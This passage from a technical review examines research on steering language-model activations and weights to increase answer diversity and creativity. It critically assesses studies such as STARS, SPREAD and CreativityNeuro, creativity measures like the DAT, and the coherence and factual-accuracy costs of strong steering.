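| 1.0 | STARS, *C* = 0.1 | 6.01 | 5.85 | 6.17 | 5.47 |
| 1.0 | STARS, *C* = 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.88 | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary sampling | 5.83 | 6.05 | 6.26 | 2.60 |
| 0.2 | STARS, *C* = 0.1 | 5.83 | 5.98 | 6.25 | 3.99 |
| 0.2 | STARS, *C* = 0.5 | 5.56 | 5.91 | 6.07 | 5.08 |

At the stronger setting, the ideas differed more from one another but were individually less original. Zhu and colleagues conclude that STARS increases diversity without degrading quality, which fits the weaker setting better. The drop in originality may depend on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, originality rose by about 0.1 at every temperature, though that test used only one seed.

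The near doubling of diversity at a temperature of 0.2 is also less impressive than it looks, because raising the temperature makes ordinary sampling more varied without steering. Ordinary sampling at 1.0 scored higher than strongly steered sampling at 0.2 on diversity, originality and clarity, and about the same on feasibility. Comparing both methods at 1.0 is fairer, and there STARS added between 0.2 and 0.5 points of diversity.

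For the keyword "periodic table", for example, ordinary sampling produced the idea of an interactive app four times. The ideas from STARS were an app, an AI system for predicting reactions, a table of quantum states, and a way of matching genetic variations to medical treatments using the structure of the periodic table. These four ideas are clearly different, but it is hard to see how the last one could work.

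Zhu and colleagues also asked a model to roll a die. Without steering, it gave 2 and 3 a combined probability of 86%, and 6 almost none. Steering with *C* = 7 made 2 and 3 less likely and gave every number a probability of at least 3%, but 1 became the most likely result, at 36%.

The extra computation in STARS added 0.1 to 2 seconds per question, which was 2% to 11% of the original time for three of the models and 66% for Qwen2.5-3B.

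### Spread-out activations and different solutions

Much of the practical interest in diverse answers comes from best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes several solutions and a selector picks the best. This helps little if every solution repeats the same mistake. Khanh, Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent such repetition in mathematics with a method called SPREAD, described in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (AAAI 2026).

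They argue that measures based on words or meaning may miss differences in reasoning, so they use the spread of the hidden activations as a proxy. They admit that this spread is not equivalent to diversity of reasoning, so increasing it does not necessarily produce different lines of reasoning.

SPREAD also maximises volume, but it adds up the squared volumes of every possible subset of the runs. Otherwise, one run might move far away while the others stayed close together. The sum has a simple form:

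sum of squared volumes = det[*I* + (*H* + *V*)ᵀ(*H* + *V*)].

For the activations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) before any push, the empty subset counts as 1, each activation contributes its squared length of 1, and the pair contributes 0.6², or 0.36, for a total of 3.36. SPREAD fixes the length of each push but doesn't require right angles. It calculates the pushes only at tokens 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 and keeps them constant in between. Each calculation adjusts one push at a time over 20 rounds. This took less than 1.8 seconds even for 32 runs and activations with 16,384 entries.

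Khanh and colleagues applied SPREAD at the last layer of two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. The model does little or no computation after that layer that could turn a push into a new plan, so SPREAD mostly shifts next-token probabilities, and any change in the reasoning has to come from the different words that follow. The pushes were also much smaller than in STARS, at most about 8% of the activation's length.

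The results look best on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. With the mathematical model at a temperature of 0.2, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 16.7% to 20.0% or 26.7%, depending on the steering strength, which is a gain of one or three problems. On the two larger sets, with 500 and 675 problems, the differences were mostly small, and ordinary sampling did better in several settings. For example, at a temperature of 0.8, the mathematical model solved 51.0% of the 675-problem set without steering and 49.9% or 49.2% with it.

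The diversity results follow the same pattern. GPT-4.1-mini counted the distinct approaches among the solutions to each problem. At a temperature of 0.8, steering raised the general model's count from 3.6 to 6.8 on AIME24, but it rarely changed the count by more than 0.1 on the two larger sets. The AIME24 baseline is also erratic. As the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the unsteered counts are 6.7, 3.6, 3.4, 6.2 and 3.0, while the steered counts decline fairly smoothly. Lowering the temperature should not double the number of approaches, so some of the apparent gain may come from an unreliable baseline.

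### Searching for directions first and interpreting them afterwards

STARS and SPREAD discard their pushes after use, so there is no direction left to study. Another group of methods looks for reusable directions without deciding in advance what they should represent. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from a 2024 research programme, describes one such search. It trains a vector *v*, which the researcher adds at an early layer, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In outline, the search maximises

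Σ ‖*h*ₜ(with *v*) − *h*ₜ(without *v*)‖, summed over tokens *t*, with ‖*v*‖ = *R*,

where *h*ₜ is the later layer's activation. One prompt is enough. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and the researcher can require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The researcher then reads the steered text and decides what each vector seems to do.

In most of the cases described in the post, the text was both fluent and different at some intermediate strength. Random vectors of the same length usually led only to rephrasings, if they changed the text at all. The post's explanation is that a direction with an unusually large effect for its size is probably one that later layers use. Such directions are the opposite of the unused ones that Bernas and colleagues described.

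In the best numerical result, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem made a small Qwen model write out its steps, and its accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. But most of the 32 vectors trained on a larger model only made it rephrase its usual answer, and the researcher left measurements of diversity and fluency for later.

A similar search changed the model's weights instead. A researcher trained 20 LoRA adapters on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding each for predictions that differed from the original model's. The training also rewarded confident predictions, because without that reward the adapters produced gibberish. The researcher then subtracted the original model's average activations from each adapted model's and steered with the difference.

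Five of the 20 directions reproduced their adapter's behaviour well enough to count as linear and interpretable. Three had a clear meaning: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. Another added a third character to conversations, and reversing it made the model write alliterative, poetic text. The score for how well a direction matched its adapter ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86, so the choice of the top five is partly a matter of judgement.

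Directions that each represent a specific concept, such as empathy, could make answers more varied if each answer were steered with a different one. The diversity would then come from how a researcher assigns the directions. Steering every answer with the same direction might make the set more uniform.

### Diversity as a side effect of steering for quality or language

A fixed direction can nevertheless increase diversity when researchers built it for another purpose. In June 2026, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, used steering to generate training examples in 11 languages, many of which have little existing data. They worked with two Llama 3.1 and two Gemma 2 models and built two kinds of direction:

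- A quality direction is the average activation on human-written text minus the average on the same text after a machine had translated it into another language and back.
- A language direction is the average activation on one language minus the average on the other ten.

They had the steered models write short texts for classifying sentiment and topic, then trained a smaller model on those texts. On average, the smaller model's performance improved for every combination of model, direction and layer. These averages use the best steering strength for each case, chosen on separate validation data. When each layer had a single fixed strength, steering for quality at early layers without examples in the prompt helped in about 80% of cases instead of 98%.

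Cegin and colleagues also measured lexical diversity, based on the share of three-character sequences that are unique, and embedding diversity, the average cosine distance between texts. Both generally rose with steering when the prompt had no examples, especially in early layers and smaller models. When the prompt had examples, embedding diversity rose in 16 of the 24 combinations of model, direction and layer, and lexical diversity rose in 17.

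In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, language steering at an early layer raised embedding diversity by 57%, while quality steering at a middle layer lowered it by 45%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, early-layer language steering raised embedding diversity by 44% but lowered lexical diversity by 30%. The same steering also reduced fluency, use of the right language and agreement with the requested label by about 10% each, as scored by a language model. Some of the added variety may therefore be errors.

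There is reason to doubt that either of the two directions represents diversity. In both Llama models, they point in nearly opposite directions for eight of the 11 languages, most consistently in the early layers. Yet steering the early layers with either one raised average embedding diversity. The language direction raised it by 57% in the smaller model and 44% in the larger one, and the quality direction raised it by 2% and 16%. If either direction represented diversity, steering with the other should have reduced it. It seems more likely that both moved the model away from its usual answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the averages combine languages and steering strengths.

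### Neurons that widen the next-token distribution

The best candidate for an internal control of variety comes from older research on confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, change a model's confidence in the next token without changing which token is most likely. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons because they have large weights but seem to have almost no direct effect on the output.

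In the last two steps of its computation, the model divides the final activation by a measure of its overall size (layer normalisation), then multiplies the result by a matrix to get a score for every token. Changes along a few directions have almost no effect on the output of this matrix. GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, has about a dozen such directions. Entropy neurons add to the activation along these directions. This doesn't favour any token, but it makes the activation larger, so the normalisation shrinks everything else and all the scores move closer together.

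For example, suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2. The model converts scores to probabilities using exponentials, which gives 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor in the normalisation, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first token is still more likely. Doubling the temperature has the same effect.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by holding one neuron at a time at its average activity and measuring the change in prediction error, then repeating the measurement with the normalisation prevented from responding. Blocking the normalisation's response made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

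They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which a model tends to fall back on when uncertain. Making common tokens more likely can widen the distribution but also make the text blander, so a wider distribution doesn't always mean more inventive choices.

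An intervention test shows that entropy neurons control a model's uncertainty about the next token. They appear to help the model avoid confident mistakes. For instance, when a passage starts to repeat itself, they lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. As with vocabulary entropy, more variety in single words doesn't imply more ideas. These neurons act much like a temperature setting, so they probably share its limits. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that higher temperatures made stories more varied in only one of the three model versions they tested.

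STARS offers the strongest evidence that changing activations can make a set of answers more varied, but none of this work shows that the model has an internal concept of diversity. STARS calculates the differences between runs from outside the model, so no single run needs to represent what the others are doing. In ordinary use, a model has no access to its other answers, so it could at most represent something like a tendency to avoid the obvious choice. To find a direction for that tendency, researchers would have to add the same vector to every run and show that answers to new prompts vary more than they do with a random vector of equal length. They would also have to show that subtracting the vector makes the answers vary less.

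## Human ratings and transfer to new tasks

A creativity direction should work on tasks that researchers did not use to find it, and people should be able to notice its effect. To test both, Schapiro and colleagues compared adding a steering vector with scaling some of the model's weights in *CreativityNeuro*. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The two methods scored almost the same on the DAT, but only weight scaling reliably led people to rate answers on new tasks as more original.

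### Adding a vector and scaling weights

The steering vector was a standard CAA direction. Schapiro and colleagues scored lists that a model had written for the DAT, then subtracted the average activation on the lowest-scoring quarter from the average on the highest-scoring quarter. They added this vector to the residual stream in the last 30% of the layers, which had worked best in their trials.

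The other method, which gives the paper its name, changes the model itself. Each layer contains tables of weights, and the weight *W*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly input *j* affects output *i*. The method gives every weight an importance score:

*S*ᵢⱼ = Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ| × |*x*ⱼ|, summed over all tokens of all prompts,

where *x*ⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight scores high if it is large and usually receives large inputs. The method calculates the scores once on ten creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and once on ten uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". In each layer, let *C* be the top fraction ρ of weights on the creative prompts and *N* the top fraction on the uncreative prompts. The method multiplies every weight that is in *C* but not in *N* by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged.

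For example, suppose a layer has four weights of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. On the creative prompts their inputs add up to 5, 1, 2 and 1, so the scores are 5, 2, 6 and 4. On the uncreative prompts the inputs add up to 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the scores are 1, 2, 6 and 8. If ρ is one half, *C* contains the first and third weights and *N* contains the third and fourth. Only the first weight is in *C* alone, so with α = 0.5 it grows from 1 to 1.5. The third weight is in both sets, so it stays the same.

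The method chooses weights without having the model write anything, so its scores only show which weights carry a strong signal when the model reads a creative instruction. That signal may not help the model write a creative answer.

The two methods also push the model differently. CAA adds the same vector whatever the model is working on. Scaling the weights adds

α Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ, summed over the selected weights for output *i*,

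so the size and direction of the push depend on the current input. This might help a change to carry over from word lists to other tasks, though Schapiro and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### What the directions needed to raise DAT scores

Schapiro and colleagues converted each model's average DAT score into a percentile of the human sample. The table shows averages over the six models and three temperatures.

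| Method | Source of the contrast | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scaling | Creative and uncreative prompts | 94.1 |
| CAA | The model's own high- and low-scoring DAT lists | 93.9 |
| Prompting | Creative prompts shown as examples | 87.9 |
| CAA | Creative and uncreative prompts | 87.8 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, these percentiles correspond to DAT scores of about 88.8, 88.7, 86.1 and 86.1. Weight scaling and the better version of CAA are then practically tied, since they differ by about 0.1 points on a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 6.7.

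The two versions of CAA differ more, and the version built from prompts did worse in all six models. On average, it did no better than showing the model creative prompts as examples. This fits the concern that contrasting instructions yields only a direction for being told to be creative, which would do little that a prompt can't. It also suggests that the separation Bhattarai and Alhanai measured isn't enough, because "Surprise me" and "Be precise" may separate very well even if the direction between them is the wrong one for writing unrelated words.

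The comparison doesn't show which part of the data made the difference. The better version used both text the model had written and scores for that text. Schapiro and colleagues could have separated their effects by building a third direction from unscored answers to creative and uncreative prompts. The scores also came from the DAT, the test they then used to compare the methods, so the direction may represent doing well on that test more than creativity in general.

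Weight scaling reached the same result from prompts alone, so Schapiro and colleagues call it data-free. Choosing the weights does require only prompts, but tuning the method required scored outputs. For each model, they tried four values of ρ, four of α and six sets of prompts, for 96 combinations. They collected 120 valid DAT lists for each combination at each of three temperatures, or 34,560 scored lists per model. They reported the best combination, and the paper doesn't mention checking it on new lists. For CAA, they tried only eight strengths, along with different ranges of layers. The best of 96 noisy results usually looks somewhat better than it really is, which is another reason not to read anything into the difference of 0.2 percentiles.

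The effect on the DAT came mostly from later layers. Schapiro and colleagues recovered the full gain by scaling the weights in, on average, only the last half of the layers, though the share needed ranged from 29% in one Qwen model to 81% in one Llama model. When they started from the first layer instead, they needed 78% of the layers on average to recover 95% of the gain. No single layer recovered more than 72% of it. Banerjee and colleagues, however, found that early layers correlated best with novel code. They probed partly written programs, whereas the DAT measures the choice of single words, which depends heavily on the last layers. The results may therefore reflect the tasks more than where creativity is located.

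### Ratings by 720 people

To test whether the gains carried over, Schapiro and colleagues took the settings with the largest significant DAT gain for each model and used them on two other tasks. One was the AUT, with a brick, a paperclip and a fork as the objects. The other came from *The Task Task* (Chu, Hu and Ullman, 2024), in which people and GPT-4 invented challenges for a game show. This task asks for an interesting new problem, whereas most creativity tests ask for an unusual solution to a given problem.

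For each combination of model, task and steering method, Schapiro and colleagues generated 20 texts with steering and 20 without. They recruited 30 people online for each of the 24 combinations, 720 in total. Every rater saw five steered and five unsteered texts in random order, without knowing which were which, and rated them on sliders from 0 to 100. Because some people give higher scores than others, the researchers converted each rating to the number of standard deviations it was from that person's average.

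In one of the best-rated steered challenges, contestants must build a periscope from supplies that include encyclopedias, wrapping paper, a broomstick and two mirrors, and use it to spot a target behind a bookcase. In one of the best-rated unsteered challenges from the same model, they must use a catapult made from a skateboard and a bicycle inner tube to launch a raw egg into a wading pool.

The researchers report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. For weight scaling, the averages over six models were:

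| Task | Rating | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| AUT | Originality | +0.36 |
| AUT | Surprise | +0.43 |
| Task Task | Originality | +0.40 |
| Task Task | Creativity | +0.24 |

An effect of 0.36 is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen steered text would be rated more original than a randomly chosen unsteered one about 60% of the time. On the AUT, steering raised originality ratings in all six models, significantly in four, and its effect on surprise was significant in five. The gains came with lower usefulness ratings and some loss of factual accuracy.

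CAA did not produce reliable gains on either task. Schapiro and colleagues show its effect sizes only in a chart and give no averages, but they conclude that activation steering fails to generalise beyond the DAT.

### How far to trust the ratings

This is much better evidence than earlier studies of creativity steering provided. Olson and colleagues relied on one model, one task and apparently a single human annotator. The researchers here also chose the settings using the DAT, rather than searching for those that raters would like best, so the new tasks are a reasonably fair test.

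However, each comparison uses only 20 steered and 20 unsteered texts, and adding raters doesn't make this sample larger. If two or three of the steered texts happen to be excellent, every rater who sees them will raise the steered average, and the result may not hold for another 20 texts.

Schapiro and colleagues say they treated each rater as an independent sample, but their results are hard to reconcile with this. With one average per rater for each condition, an effect would have to reach about 0.52 to be significant. Five significant results out of six, with an average effect of only 0.43, would then be nearly impossible. The tests probably counted every rating separately, which gives 150 ratings per condition and lowers the threshold to about 0.23. But ratings of the same text are not independent. If the text accounted for a fifth of the variation in ratings, the threshold would rise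 to about 0.35, and some of the results might no longer be significant.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had a similar problem when 26 professional writers judged expressions from the same passages. They used a regression that gives each writer and each source passage a separate baseline:

log odds(creative) = β₀ + β₁ × novelty + source + *u*(writer) + *u*(passage).

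The *u* terms account for how generous each writer is and how easy it is to write creatively about each passage's subject. A similar model for CreativityNeuro, with a term for every rater and every text, would show how much the effects depend on a few good answers.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why all six models showed a positive effect on the AUT. If weight scaling had no effect on originality, this would happen only about once in 64 attempts, assuming the models' results are independent. This argument doesn't depend on how the researchers counted the ratings.

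The paper also has two inconsistencies. It describes ten ratings for each of 40 texts, which would require 400, but thirty raters with ten texts each give only 300. The printed AUT examples are about uses for a book, which isn't one of the three objects. Neither seems serious enough to explain the results, but both make the details harder to check.

A more important omission is the lack of a random control. Schapiro and colleagues didn't scale an equal number of randomly chosen weights or add a random vector of the same length. They compared their methods with changes in temperature and other sampling settings on the DAT, but not in the human study. The ratings therefore show that scaling these weights made answers seem more original, but scaling other weights might have worked as well.

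### Why the steering vector did not transfer

The simplest explanation is that the CAA direction represented a way to score well on the DAT. A direction computed from high- and low-scoring word lists could make a model choose rarer nouns from unrelated subjects, which would help it name ten unrelated words but wouldn't help it much in finding a clever use for a fork.

Other work suggests that steering vectors often depend on the task used to find them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both also among the CreativityNeuro models. For each style, they had the model answer general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, with instructions to use or avoid the style. They took the difference in means, tuned its layer and strength on the same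 kind of question, then used it to steer summaries and emails.

Many vectors became weaker on the new tasks, especially on summaries. Vectors for addressing the reader as "you" and for organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models, but the vector for writing in the style of a tweet worked much better on the new task. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors partly capture how a style appears in one kind of task. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because one language model scored the original questions from 0 to 100 and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The 36 styles include similes, personification and imagery, but not creativity itself.

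Schapiro and colleagues suggest that changing weights generalises better than changing activations, and cite similar findings for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their experiment can't establish this, because the two methods also used different data. The CAA direction came from answers to the DAT, while the weight changes came from prompts that, depending on the model, might ask for stories, jokes or unusual solutions. The version of CAA built from those prompts did worse on the DAT, so they did not test it on the new tasks, where it might have transferred better than the version they tested.

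The AUT may not have been a completely new task for weight scaling, because one of the six prompt sets is about unusual uses for a brick, which was also one of the test objects. This overlap would matter only for models whose best settings used that set, and it can't explain the gains on the Task Task.

The comparison also covers only standard CAA, as Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge. They chose its strength for short word lists, and longer answers might need a different one. They also did not test whether the two methods differ significantly from each other. Even if only one method has a significant effect, the difference between the two could be due to chance. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that one kind of direction, built from DAT answers, raised DAT scores without reliably making answers to other tasks more original.

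### Less alike without being more original

Schapiro and colleagues also measured mode collapse, which CAA reduced more than the human ratings would suggest. On the DAT, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all its words without steering, 18.9% with CAA and 15.3% with weight scaling. Vocabulary entropy rose by 0.40 with CAA and 0.59 with weight scaling, which multiplies the effective number of words by about 1.5 and 1.8, respectively.

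The measure for the longer answers was embedding homogeneity, the average similarity between answers. The table shows how much steering lowered it relative to the unsteered models.

| Task | Comparison | CAA | Weight scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | Within a model | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| AUT | Between models | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Task Task | Within a model | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Task Task | Between models | 2.5% | 6.3% |

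On the AUT, CAA reduced repetition among a single model's answers almost three times as much as weight scaling did, but only weight scaling reliably raised originality ratings. Judged only by the similarity between answers, CAA would have looked like the better way to make a model creative on this task.

This result is one of the clearest signs in steering research that diversity can increase without a matching increase in creativity. CAA may have produced a wider range of ideas that were each as ordinary as before, such as using a brick as a doorstop in one answer and as a bookend in another. Or it may have mainly changed the wording, which also affects embeddings. Schapiro and colleagues don't report whether the differences in similarity are significant, so the exact ranking of the two methods is uncertain. But CAA lowered similarity on all four measures, which seems unlikely if the vector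 had stopped working outside the DAT. The vector seems to have kept some effect on variety but lost most of its effect on originality.

### Whether the DAT measures creativity in models

CreativityNeuro's settings all came from DAT scores, so it matters what a high score means. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gave the DAT and three other tests to 55 models and compared the scores with results on seven benchmarks. Schapiro also led the CreativityNeuro study.

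More capable models tend to score higher on all tests, so a test might predict good writing only because it tracks general ability. To adjust for this, the researchers predicted each benchmark score from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and then correlated the DAT with the part of each score that MMLU-Pro did not predict. The table shows the correlations before and after this adjustment.

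| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with DAT | After adjusting for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Creative writing, judged by users | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench | Creative writing, judged by a model | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur | Short stories with required elements, judged by models | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Kombine | Combining unrelated ideas | 0.69 | 0.32 (not significant) |
| LiveIdeaBench | Scientific ideas | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |
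| Hivemind | Variety across answers | 0.30 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality across answers | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

Of the four tests, only the DAT predicted scores on all three writing benchmarks beyond what general ability predicted. None of the tests predicted variety across answers. The researchers call this pattern jagged creativity, meaning that a model can connect distant ideas within one answer and still give nearly the same answer every time.

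The Hivemind comparison includes only 25 models, so its result for variety is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.6. The raw lists show more convincingly that a model can score high on the DAT and still repeat the same words from list to list. GPT-5.4 had the highest average DAT score, yet "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came fifth, included "justice" in all 40 of its lists, even at a temperature of 2.

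The researchers also compared five pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after training to follow instructions. Three of the pairs involve models that the CreativityNeuro study steered, but this comparison used them without steering. Each model wrote 40 lists of ten words, so it could have used up to 400 different words.

| Model | DAT score before | DAT score after | Different words before | Different words after | Most repeated word after |
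|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | "basket" (40 of 40 lists) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | "fjord" (19 of 40) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | "ocean" (33 of 40) |

The smaller Llama model scored well above the human average of about 78 even though it gave practically the same list 40 times, so CreativityNeuro's separate measurements of vocabulary are essential.

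A simple program can also do very well on the DAT without anything we would call creativity. It starts with a random noun and keeps adding the word that is least similar, on average, to those already on the list. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. (This DAT score is unrelated to CreativityNeuro's percentile of 94.1.) A language model could have learned a similar procedure or memorised a list of distant words, and steering might strengthen either.

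The evidence for the DAT is modest even in people. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between the DAT and the AUT, and of about 0.17 to 0.22 between the AUT and self-reported creative achievement.

The correlations also don't show what happens when researchers steer one model to a higher DAT score, because they compare different models. Better training may improve both writing and the ability to list distant words, so raising the score another way need not improve the writing. For example, CAA in the CreativityNeuro study raised DAT scores to the 94th percentile without a reliable gain in originality on the AUT or the Task Task.

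### Unusual phrases and model judges

Another common automatic measure is n-gram novelty, which is high when a text contains word sequences that are rare or absent in a very large collection of other texts. Saakyan and colleagues compared it with 8,618 judgments by their 26 writers, who rated expressions in passages from the *New Yorker* and by language models. To count as creative, an expression had to seem novel, make sense on its own and fit its context.

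An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But about 91% of the judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions were still negative, partly because writers rarely call anything creative. They found novelty in only 7% of all judgments, so the 9% rate in this quarter is above average. N-gram novelty also misses good writing in plain words. One writer praised the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which scores low on the measure.

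In model-written text, unusual phrases tended to fit their context less well. GPT-5, for example, wrote "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which struck a writer as out of place. For each standard deviation increase in novelty, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 16% for OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and by about 38% for its larger successor, OLMo-2. Human writing showed no such decline. A steering method that makes a model choose rarer phrases could therefore improve its novelty score while making the writing worse.

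Language models are the usual alternative to such formulas, and many steering studies use them as judges. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well they find expressions that writers had marked, using the F1 score, which is 100 when a judge finds every marked expression and flags nothing else. GPT-5 scored about 41 on novel expressions and about 14 on expressions that didn't fit their context, compared with 10 and 2 for random guesses. In a separate set of passages, the number of novel expressions that GPT-5 found helped predict which passage expert writers preferred, but the number of ill-fitting ones did not. A model judge is better at detecting novel expressions than ill-fitting ones, so it may overrate a steering method that produces more of both.

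## What steering costs in usefulness, coherence and accuracy

Nearly every steering method has a strength setting, and turning it up far enough ruins the text. Answers may become less useful, less coherent or less accurate well before that point. Any gain in originality or variety therefore has to be weighed against what the model does worse at the same strength.

### Why a stronger push breaks the text

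Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of strength in a simplified model. It has no layers after the steered one, and it has learned its training data perfectly. Steering it with strength α multiplies the probability of each token *z* by *e* to the power α*M*(*z*), and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. *M*(*z*) measures how strongly the direction favours the token:

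*M*(*z*) = average of ln *p*(*z*) after the positive texts − average of ln *p*(*z*) after the negative texts.

A token gains probability only while its *M* is above the average *M* of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As favoured tokens take over, that average rises and overtakes one token after another. Most tokens therefore become more likely, reach a peak and then fade. Here is an invented case with three words, whose *M* values are 0, 1 and 2:

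| Strength α | Ordinary word | Unusual word | Very rare word | Effective number of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 1.3 |

At a moderate strength, the model chooses almost evenly among the three words. At a high strength, it favours a different word and its choices are less varied than before steering, so the same direction that reduces mode collapse can also cause it.

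Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that steering is useful at a middle range of strengths, where words for the target concept become more likely but the distribution has not yet collapsed. Probabilities peak at different strengths for different prompts, so any fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They report that eleven language models behave much as the theory predicts. However, the theory treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which creativity does not have.

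In real transformers, later layers also rescale the activation before using it. If the added vector is much longer than the activation, the rescaled result is nearly the same for every prompt, and the model loses much of its information about what the user asked.

### An inverted U across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how the effects of steering rise and fall with its strength in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 50 behaviours, including punctuation habits, personality traits, personas such as a pirate, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions and used the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15 as the steering direction. They steered at strengths from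 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

Trait scores rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength increased and approached zero at the top of the range, so both were already reduced at the strength where trait scores peaked. The later fall in trait scores probably comes from the loss of coherence, since text that repeats one nautical word no longer sounds like a pirate.

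Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. These averages cover all trials, so they appear to include steering strengths that nobody would choose. They show how much steering can lower coherence and relevance, but not how much it lowers them at the best setting.

Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on personas (67.1 against 88.7) and public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge. Creativity is not among the 50 behaviours, but it seems to need both disposition and knowledge. A playful tone resembles a disposition, but finding a workable new use for a paperclip also requires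 knowing its physical properties. If Bas and Novak are right, steering should make answers sound inventive more easily than it makes the ideas good.

The distance between the positive and negative activations did not predict which behaviours would steer well (*r* = −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio did predict steering, but it also accounts for how much the activations vary within each set, and they measured a preference between two given answers instead of free text. In Bas and Novak's test of a vegan persona, directions built from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

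### Invented facts in summaries

Researchers can check whether steering introduces false statements by comparing a model's summary with its source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while they summarised chat dialogues, news stories and scientific papers. They built each direction from 100 contrasting pairs of texts and used steering strengths from −5 to 5. They did not rescale the vectors, so a strength of 1 adds the full average difference between the positive and negative texts.

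Steering controlled the summaries' topic, sentiment and reading difficulty, but quality fell substantially beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the direction. For example, steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the direction. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering reading difficulty, presumably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing what happened. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before quality fell.

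The first stage is a particular problem for research on creativity, because an invented event is an error in a summary but may raise a story's originality score. Researchers who test only fiction could therefore mistake this damage for an improvement. Braun and colleagues identified the two stages by reading examples, so they don't report how often the model invents facts at each steering strength.

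Prompting hardly affected quality but gave weaker control in small models. For Llama 1B on news, asking for an optimistic summary raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Combining the two allowed a lower steering strength. To move average sentiment by half a point, Gemma 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone and 0.5 with a matching prompt. Braun and colleagues consider this combination the best compromise, although high strengths still damaged the summaries.

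They also tried steering only when it seemed necessary. At each token, they measured how far the activation lay along the line from the negative average to the positive average, and did not steer if it was beyond the positive average. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

### Usefulness and factual knowledge in CreativityNeuro

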